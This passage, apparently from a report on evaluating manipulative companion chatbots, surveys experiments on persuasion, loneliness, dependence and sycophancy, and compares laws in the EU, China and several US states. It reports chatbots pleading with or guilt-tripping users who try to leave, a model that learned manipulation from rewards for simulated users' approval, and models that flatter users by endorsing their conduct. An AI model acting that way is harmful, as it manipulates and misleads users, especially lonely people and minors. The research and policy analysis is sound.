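The DeepMind researchers distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. If a companion tells a grieving user that it will be miserable all night without them, it has treated them badly even if they log off at once. One user who ignores the message may be unharmed, but a company that sends it to a million people can't know in advance who will ignore it and who will lie awake feeling guilty. A high propensity is therefore a reason to change a chatbot even when its average efficacy is close to zero.

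When a chatbot has a large effect on what people do, evaluators need to check how it produced the change and whether people are better off for it. A chatbot that uses accurate evidence to talk someone out of a terrible investment has changed their behaviour a great deal and done nothing wrong, but a ranking based only on influence could rate it as worse than a manipulative chatbot that rarely succeeds.

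The DeepMind outcomes can't show whether anyone was better off, because neither fund was clearly the wrong choice and reasonable people disagree about facial recognition. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records changes in belief and behaviour whether the chatbot's arguments were manipulative or sound.

### Strangers, short chats and small stakes

These experiments are only a rough guide to emotional manipulation by companion apps. The DeepMind researchers list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. As in the farewell experiments, participants had only just met the chatbot. The finding that guilt was associated with less persuasion may not apply to goodbyes, because guilt about a public policy is different from guilt about abandoning a companion.

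Paid sessions with small stakes may exaggerate a chatbot's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid for their attention, and many people would close a political chatbot after one message. Switching between two invented supplements is also easy when the choice has no consequences.

Experiments often exclude the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness because the experiment might have distressed them. As with similar exclusions in gambling research, the average result is therefore not evidence that the most vulnerable users, such as people with depression, are safe.

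Some researchers use simulated people for tests that would be unethical with real ones. In the DeepMind studies, the version told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, about twice the rate with real participants. The researchers think the rate was higher because simulated users talk differently. With simulated users, the researchers were also free to give the model more aggressive instructions. A benchmark with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how often a chatbot manipulates people.

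### Telling people afterwards

Manipulation experiments usually require deception, because people who know the chatbot is hiding an aim, and what its aim is, will respond differently. *The Hidden Puppet Master* treated its study as "authorized deception" and had ethics board approval. Participants agreed to the procedure without knowing the chatbot's hidden aim, and the researchers avoided subjects such as self-harm.

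Debriefing is the main safeguard. Sabour and colleagues explained the study's purpose, told participants which option was best in each scenario and said why the others might be harmful. The DeepMind participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. They needed a thorough debriefing because the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

A quiz can show that people understood the explanation, but it doesn't measure whether their beliefs have returned to where they were. Researchers could measure that by asking for the same ratings again after the debriefing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* did something similar by revealing which products were sponsored and letting people reconsider whether to keep their choice or take cash instead. Real actions are harder to undo. The petition experiments also ended with a debriefing, but by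 then participants had sent their names and email addresses to a campaign.

Measuring lasting effects makes the problem worse. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot, without being told that it was meant to change their judgements. Their judgements shifted, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The sample is small, but if results like this hold up, debriefing people immediately may wipe out the effect researchers want to measure, while waiting leaves participants with views that the experiment covertly changed.

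## Dependence, loneliness and wellbeing over longer use

Many people turn to companion apps because they are lonely, and some feel better afterwards. A measure that treated all repeated use as a sign of manipulation would wrongly count this relief as harm. Researchers have measured how much relief people feel and whether it lasts after the conversation ends. They have also looked for people who come to depend on a chatbot without being any better off.

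### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes with an AI companion. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, much the same as for people who chatted with another participant. It fell by 3 points among people who watched YouTube, a drop that could be chance, and rose by 5 among people who did nothing. Only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 37 watched YouTube, so the evidence that a chatbot reduces loneliness more than doing nothing is much stronger than the evidence that it does so more than watching videos.

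A larger experiment tested how a chatbot's behavior affects loneliness by giving 1,381 people chatbots built on GPT-4 with different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot that could help only with arithmetic, units and grammar had no measurable effect. People felt far more "heard" by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25), and feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed. The assistant had instructions not to respond emotionally, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have reduced loneliness more than it did.

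The relief seems useful but short-lived. In a third experiment, 314 people talked to the companion every day for a week, and their loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points during each chat. But loneliness also declined over the week among people who only answered the daily questions. De Freitas (2026) says in a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, that the benefit doesn't accumulate from one session to the next.

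Longer trials have had mixed results, perhaps partly because they used different comparison groups. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion app ended up with better wellbeing than students who didn't. He also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games.

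The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a similar result. For two weeks, 296 first-year students either texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a fellow student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, although Sam improved mood compared with journaling. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. The researchers think companion chatbots could do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than for students on a campus full of potential friends.

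Companion chatbots therefore look better when compared with no activity than with another daily activity. The benefit may still be real, since many lonely people would otherwise do nothing, but a trial without an alternative activity can't show that the chatbot itself was responsible.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

MIT and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of longer use. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three types of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen), making nine groups.

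The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table below groups the main findings by type of evidence.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text | Random assignment |
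| At equal time spent, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users | Random assignment, with an adjustment for time |
| At equal time spent, people with personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose freely | Random assignment, with an adjustment for time |
| People who talked longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable | Correlation |
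| Loneliness and time with other people both fell over the month | Before and after, with no chatbot-free group |

The trial's best-known finding, that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long participants talked to the chatbot. Even the heavier users did not use it for long. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

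Adjusting for time also makes the advantage of voice less certain. Voice made people talk longer, so a comparison of voice and text users who all talked for six minutes sets typical voice users against unusually keen text users. Since keener users tended to be lonelier and more dependent, text could look worse at equal time even if voice reduced neither loneliness nor dependence.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations without anyone reading them. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group of people produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.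 In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in each group did.

On the real platform, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice when they can, while those who want practical help tend to type. A company that looked only at its usage data could easily mistake this difference between users for an effect of voice.

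### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with chatbots that try to build a relationship.

The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that they could adjust to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. At one extreme, the model joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

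At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions somewhat less and the cold ones more. A company that chooses between models by first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people enjoy a warm one after a month.

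People with relationship-seeking models felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended (separation distress), a sign of wanting that grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Most of the growth came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access to the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that a routine was ending. But people with these models also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, which is harder to explain by such regret.

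Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by how their own ratings had changed, and found that 23% had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers call this a signal of dependency formation. But about a quarter of people would have landed in this group if both ratings had drifted up or down at random, so the difference between models is more informative. Among people who talked to a relationship-seeking model, one more in every 23 showed this pattern than among those who talked to a colder one. When the conversations were also personal, the difference was one more in every 11.

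Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a moderate setting (0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the strongest setting put some people off. An evaluator who looked only for gushing, over-familiar replies could therefore miss the versions that people find hardest to give up. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

None of this made people measurably healthier or less lonely. Relationship-seeking had an average effect of zero on emotional health over four weeks, and the margin of error (0.05 standard deviations either way) rules out all but a very small effect. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, people who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed personal matters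 had not got worse. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that personal conversations failed to help people rather than directly harmed them, though they hadn't randomly assigned people to the group who talked to the chatbot once.

### Flattery that people rate highly

A reply can also please people while making their judgement worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of them got a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed what they had done. They rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

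Chatbots often behave like this without special instructions. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Science* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the study included 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had voted to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. Reddit votes don't settle who was at fault, but a model that sides with the user in half of such cases would not be much use as a critic.

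The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the evidence, because people said after a single conversation whether they would come back, and nobody checked whether they did. The live experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so flattery may have made people more stubborn, or the franker chatbot may have made them more conciliatory. Either way, people who received worse advice by the researchers' standard were more satisfied, much as users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

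### Healthy and unhealthy attachment

Feeling attached to a chatbot isn't a disorder in itself. Psychologists first developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers. It holds that people under stress seek out someone who makes them feel safe. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four usual signs of attachment: they try to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it in other parts of their lives. He concedes that the evidence for the last sign is the weakest, and that sign probably matters most for judging whether an attachment is good for someone.

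Users can become very attached to a companion chatbot. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment, which comes from reliable support, from dysfunctional attachment, in which unreliable support leaves people anxious and always seeking reassurance. On this view, a companion that is always available and kind may be fine, but one that changes personality after an update or handles a crisis badly is not. A company that tries to fix a clingy chatbot by suddenly making it cold could therefore distress the users it meant to protect.

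He also separates wanting comfort from wanting to give it. A companion that seems hurt when the user leaves appeals to the wish to give comfort, so the user loses a source of comfort by leaving and also feels they are abandoning someone in need. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are more attached. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people a longer or more personal relationship first. In the meantime, surveys could ask users separately whether the companion comforts them and whether they feel responsible for it.

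Separation distress is especially hard to interpret. De Freitas treats sadness at losing a chatbot as a normal sign of attachment, Kirk and colleagues treat it as wanting, and Fang and colleagues treat it as part of emotional dependence. Someone who would grieve for a dog isn't dependent on it in any worrying sense. To identify dependence, researchers also need to ask whether people have tried to cut down and failed, and whether they have given up sleep, work or friends to keep talking to the chatbot.

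### Is it addiction?

Some users say they are addicted to chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They describe people absorbed in role-play stories ("escapist roleplay"), people who use the chatbot as a substitute friend or partner ("pseudosocial companion"), and people who can't stop asking it questions ("epistemic rabbit hole"). They think that in all three cases the chatbot gives users exactly what they want for almost no effort.

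The distinction is useful because the remedies may differ. Replacing the chatbot with another activity, for instance, seemed to help most with role-play. Compulsive questioning may also have little to do with affection for the chatbot, so a test for guilt appeals could miss it.

Many of the accounts fit the six components that psychologists often use to describe behavioural addictions:

- the activity dominates the person's thoughts
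- they use it to change their mood
- they need more and more of it
- they feel bad without it
- it conflicts with the rest of their life
- they relapse after trying to stop

There are good reasons to be wary of the label, however. Shen and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so nearly everyone in the sample already thought there was a problem. The posts can't show how common such problems are or whether a clinician would agree with the posters. Researchers have also borrowed many of their definitions from work on social media and other technologies. Some components of these definitions describe ordinary attachment quite well, since a person who has just fallen in love also thinks about little else and is miserable when apart.

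Critics whom Shen and colleagues cite say there is too little evidence of real damage to people's lives. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, the closest recognised condition, requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. No four-week trial could establish anything comparable for chatbots. In the 21-day trial that De Freitas describes, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

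Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people, and some of the accounts do describe conflict and relapse. "Dependence" seems the safer word, at least until someone measures lost sleep, missed work and damaged relationships in a sample that isn't self-selected. Like the Problem Gambling Severity Index, dependence scales can't show which product feature is responsible. For example, Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". Someone who backs out of deleting their account three times after reading that may have an addiction, or may just be responding to a persuasive message.

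### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Surveys often find that people who use companion apps a lot are lonelier than people who don't. This could happen even if the apps reduce loneliness. Suppose lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and everyone else scores 40, and only the lonely people use an app, which lowers their score by 5. Users would then average 55 and non-users 40, so the app would look harmful even though it had helped every user.

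In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, surveying them over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

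The broader measure is more trustworthy, so the study is stronger evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonely. Folk told 404 Media that he was wary of calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A breakup, for example, can leave someone lonely and give them a reason to download Replika.

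*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the end saw less of other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people.

The link through in-person contact is very small, though. Multiplying its two steps gives

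−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

so someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route. All three measures also came from the final survey, so the order could be the opposite, with people who had lost touch with friends turning to a chatbot. And only 439 of the original 1,182 participants (37%) answered that survey. If the people who were doing worst, or best, were less likely to reply, the result could be off in either direction.

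Several of the same researchers contributed to a Stanford report from a workshop co-organised with Anthropic. In it, Hancock, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the net effect of AI companionship as an open question and call for more long-term studies, with companies giving academics access to real-world data. They also describe companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", because people also confide in general-purpose chatbots.

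Changes that companies make to their apps are another source of evidence, because users don't choose when they happen. De Freitas describes how Reddit posts by Replika users became sadder after the company removed erotic role-play. This is fairly convincing evidence that losing a companion's familiar character hurts users, but it doesn't show whether having the companion had been good or bad for them.

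Random assignment is the best solution, but researchers can't ethically make people use a companion for four hours a day. They can encourage existing heavy users to cut down. A company could offer a random half of them a daily time reminder, then compare everyone in the two halves, including people who ignored it:

effect per minute = difference in loneliness ÷ difference in daily minutes

If the half with reminders talked for 20 minutes less a day than the other half and ended up 2 points less lonely, each daily minute would account for 0.1 points. This estimate is valid only if the reminder affects loneliness solely by reducing use, which would not be true if the message made people feel ashamed of their companion. The estimate also applies only to people who use the companion less when reminded. People who can't cut down are the most likely to be dependent, and measuring the effect on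 them would require a different study.

Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that a Carnegie Mellon University team is trying to spot such people earlier by reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating long conversations between chatbots and artificial users. The court documents describe how some relationships went wrong, but the same early signs may be common among people who come to no harm. Simulations let researchers study how a chatbot behaves as a relationship develops, without putting anyone at risk, but they can't measure whether real users lose touch with their friends.

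## What laws on manipulative chatbots require someone to prove

Suppose a companion app answers a user's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the lines from the farewell audit. In the European Union, a regulator would have to show that the app's behaviour distorted the user's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. In Washington State, from 1 January 2027, the message itself would be most of the evidence needed, provided that the company knew the user was under 18. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots has no rule against such a message, whatever the user's age.

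### Europe's test of harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and protects people of any age. To establish a breach, a regulator has to show that:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- their aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision
- the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken
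- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble says that nobody needs to have intended the harm, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban also recognise that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from rewards for human approval. This matters for companion apps because the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned manipulation from such rewards.

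Experiments can provide good evidence that a chatbot changed someone's decision. The curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people chatting 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Significant harm is harder to prove. If the hook worked equally well every night for a year, a user would lose about eight hours (82 × 365 ÷ 3,600), which few people would call significant harm. The Act counts harm that builds up over time, so a regulator would have a better case against a companion that gradually persuaded someone to drop their friends. But the regulator would need evidence about the same users over months, and the company would have most of it.

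Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and has a similar harm requirement. According to the guidelines, loneliness doesn't in principle count as such a situation because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users and doesn't require proof of harm, but it doesn't cover private chats with a companion. It applies only to online platforms, which are services that spread their users' content to the public. An app where people publish characters for others to use might qualify for that part of its service. Article 25 has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, but it exempts small companies. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, so a confusing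 subscription page would usually be a matter for consumer law.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission has been preparing to deal with dark patterns and addictive design, could fill some of these gaps. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it became law.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

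China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, AI tools may no longer "induce emotional dependence or addiction", cater excessively to users or damage their real relationships. The rules also restrict AI romantic relationships involving children. In TechRadar's translation, an "and" joins the three general prohibitions, so it is unclear whether a regulator would have to prove one or all three. If one is enough, excessive flattery alone would be a breach, but if all three are required, the test would be almost as demanding as Europe's.

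Companion chatbots must also undergo safety evaluations, so companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can't just wait for an injured user to complain. The general prohibitions cover adults too. But evaluators would still need to define dependence, and separation distress alone doesn't establish it.

### California's law and the clause it lost

California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The July 2025 draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, or from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" (California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, *Companion Chatbots*, 2025).

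Part of that clause would have been easy to enforce, because an inspector could have opened an app's random card draws, recorded the results, and shown that the rewards were unpredictable. But it is far from clear that a chatbot's ordinary reply counts as a "reward". The wording about engagement would have covered the curiosity hook, but also a friendly question about how an exam went.

Neither part survived. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires:

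- a notice that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- a published protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts
- a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- for users the company knows are minors, a statement that they are talking to AI, a reminder to take a break every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit material

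Someone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The committee explained that a missing notice wouldn't be enough without concrete harm. For example, a user might have a case if the chatbot failed to refer them to a crisis service and they then had a mental health episode. Pleading isn't a violation, so a user whose companion pleads with them every night has no case under this law, even if the pleading harms them.

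The draft also required companies to report how often a chatbot was the first to mention suicide, which would have measured the chatbot's own behaviour. The final law requires them to report only the number of crisis referrals and a description of their protocols. The committee had warned that the reporting requirement might breach the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because a federal court had blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial posts.

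Late amendments also replaced independent audits with self-reporting, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Legislature. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, Virginia's legislative commission on technology and science, says the bill changed substantially at the request of industry representatives and that many advocacy groups then withdrew their support.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). That month's child-safety bills also included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

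### States that name the tactics

Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and New York have gone further by banning particular kinds of message. The bans in all four states will take effect on 1 January 2027 and aim to protect people under 18. According to JCOTS, one reason for the focus on children is that a White House order discouraging states from regulating AI makes an exception for child safety.

The Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, discouraging breaks, isolating users from family or friends, and presenting a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship. Oregon's law also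 prohibits manipulative engagement techniques, according to *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 unsafe features. They include suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, making emotional appeals, flattering the user, implying a personal relationship, and using personal information from an earlier session. The definition of a companion is broad enough to cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

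No court has interpreted either list, so the table below gives only a plain reading of how they would apply to a 15-year-old.

| Reply | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Banned, as simulated distress | Banned, as a claim to human emotion |
| "You're leaving already?" | Arguable, as simulated abandonment | Arguable, as an emotional appeal |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | Not named, but the list is open-ended | Unclear |
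| "You were worried about your exam yesterday. How did it go?" | Allowed | Banned, as use of personal information from an earlier session |
| "Goodbye and take care." | Allowed | Allowed |

The curiosity hook worked better than any other tactic in the farewell experiments, but neither law clearly bans it. Lawmakers apparently had in mind companions that plead with users to stay, which users already dislike.

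New York's rule on personal information seems badly drafted. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from using what a child said about self-harm the day before, even though that might be the most important thing for it to remember. The rule limits how far a companion can exploit what a child has confided, but a ban on using such information to keep the child talking would also do that, while blocking far fewer helpful uses.

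The kind of proof also differs between states. Washington only requires companies to take reasonable measures, so one bad reply doesn't establish a breach. An investigator could send several hundred goodbyes from accounts registered to a 15-year-old and count the replies that appeal to guilt, but the law doesn't set an acceptable rate. The company's own tests would help prove a breach, especially if they showed that the company knew about the problem and had a simple way to fix it.

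Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that people can also sue privately. The state's consumer protection act allows these suits for injury to business or property, so a family could more easily sue over coins a child bought to keep a companion's affection than over the child's distress.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has nearly the same list of techniques as Washington's law but makes a violation harder to prove in two ways. The technique must be "intended to extend interaction", and a company complies if its preventive measures "meet or exceed industry standards". Proving intent could require internal documents like those in the Amazon Prime case, and a model may learn to plead with users without anyone intending it. The industry standard is a worse idea, because if every company's measures are poor, they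 all comply. Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions.

New York's law doesn't require proof of intent or harm. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each reply counted as one, 100 replies could cost a company up to $2.5 million. A company also has to check a user's age by an approved method before offering any of the 12 features, so an app that offered them without checking would break the law even if all its users were adults.

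These bans don't protect adults who pass the age check. For them, New York relies on an earlier law, in force since November 2025. It requires a protocol for suicidal users (New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025)) and a notice, at the start and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human (New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025)).

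### What authorities have alleged and what they have found

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered several companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. JCOTS says the FTC also asked how the companies limit harm to children and tell users and parents about the risks. Companies have to answer such an order, but it is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

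*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that three organisations sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about Replika in January 2025. They made the allegation, still unproven, that Replika's developer, Luka, had used fake testimonials and exploited users' vulnerabilities to sell upgrades.

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging that it hooks minors with deceptive, addictive "design loops", according to JCOTS. In May, Pennsylvania sued the same company over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Pennsylvania's claim should be much easier to prove, because a transcript can show what Emilie claimed to be, while Kentucky has to explain what a design loop is and show that it hooks children. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

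Mills goes too far in treating this activity as establishing "concrete legal liability". Character.AI settled five wrongful-death lawsuits in January 2026, but a settlement doesn't establish liability, and the families' allegations concerned explicit messages and encouragement of self-harm rather than attempts to prolong a chat. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 after finding inadequate age checks, no sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and poor transparency about how the company used data, but it did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone.

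Still, a claim about addictive design can succeed. JCOTS reports that Meta and YouTube were found liable for such design in a California case. Social media companies had been running experiments on engagement for years, and lawyers could use their internal research. Companion app companies may have similar records.

### Telling users it is a machine

Disclosure rules are the easiest to enforce because an inspector can check compliance by opening the app, taking a screenshot and setting a timer. The EU AI Act's disclosure rules took effect in August 2026. They don't apply when it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI.

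The usual objection to reminding users of companion apps that the companion is a machine is that they already know, and most of the evidence supports this. One woman, for example, was scared when her companion threatened suicide, even though she knew it wasn't real.

The objection is weaker for some apps and some users. Researchers auditing the app Linky couldn't always tell whether a person or a program had written to them, and a 12-year-old may be less sure than an adult what a chatbot is. A notice costs a company almost nothing, so it is worth having even if it helps few people.

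Most sessions will also end before a timed reminder appears. Even the heaviest user in the four-week trial of ChatGPT averaged under half an hour a day, and such a user would rarely see a three-hour reminder. The reminders will mainly reach people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

Telling users about a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentive may work much better. Warnings that did this greatly reduced the chatbot's influence in tests by Smith and colleagues. None of these laws requires such warnings, and their wording would need testing, because merely labelling sponsored products did very little.

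### Banning features or proving harm

A ban on named features works like the British rule against celebrating losses on slot machines. The regulator looks at what the product does and doesn't have to prove that it harmed a customer. This suits guilt appeals, which can be wrong even when they don't sway the user. It also lets a regulator act without waiting for a year of data on dependence.

Conversational behaviour is hard to define precisely. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that requirements should be testable, objective and based on concrete product features. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence". Gluck, who works for the same nonprofit, told Levy that New York's law leaves it unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness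 ends".

These criticisms apply more to some clauses than to others. Two people reading the same transcript would probably agree on whether a companion claimed to be lonely after a goodbye, since the researchers who coded the farewell audit agreed almost perfectly. Two readers would agree much less often about flattery. A state could keep the rule on claims of loneliness and drop or narrow the one on flattery.

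A ban defined by harm avoids punishing warmth that harms nobody. It also covers tactics lawmakers didn't anticipate, such as the curiosity hook. But current evidence could rarely prove a violation. JCOTS finds little scientific evidence of general, causal links between design features and emotional harm, and Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health. If a few people were seriously harmed despite this average result, a regulator would have to find them and show that the chatbot was responsible.

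The strongest argument against broad bans is that they may take away support people value. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says such bills "seek to regulate loneliness". Mills notes that users reported grief when Replika restricted romantic features in February 2023 under regulatory pressure. In the loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a caring companion helped much more than a formal assistant, and New York's list would make chatbots for teenagers more like the formal assistant. The participants in the experiment were adults and their relief was short-lived, so lawmakers could reasonably decide that children are better off without a simulated friend, but the case for taking one away from adults is much weaker.

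Feature bans in the US also raise a constitutional question, because they restrict what a chatbot may say. JCOTS describes an unresolved debate about whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and whether users have a right to hear it. It recommends that Virginia regulate design features rather than content. The two are hard to separate in a chatbot, because a design feature such as simulated guilt consists entirely of words.

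One of the commission's proposals would avoid much of this trouble by giving every user, adult or child, a "friction-free exit". It would prohibit manipulative features that make it harder to leave a chat or delete an account than to stay. A companion could still be as affectionate as the user liked until the user said goodbye. An investigator could check compliance by counting how many times a user has to say goodbye before the chat ends, without having to show harm or intent. The curiosity hook would break this rule as clearly as the guilt appeal. But the rule would not protect someone whose companion turns them against their friends earlier in the conversation, so those cases would still need a test of harm.

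## Criteria for separating manipulation from rapport

Counting how many goodbyes it takes to end a chat tests a companion's behavior only at the end of a conversation. Judging the rest of its behavior takes several kinds of evidence. The table below compares the methods that researchers and regulators have used on slot machines, websites and chatbots.

| Method | What it measures | Control | What it misses |
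|---|---|---|---|
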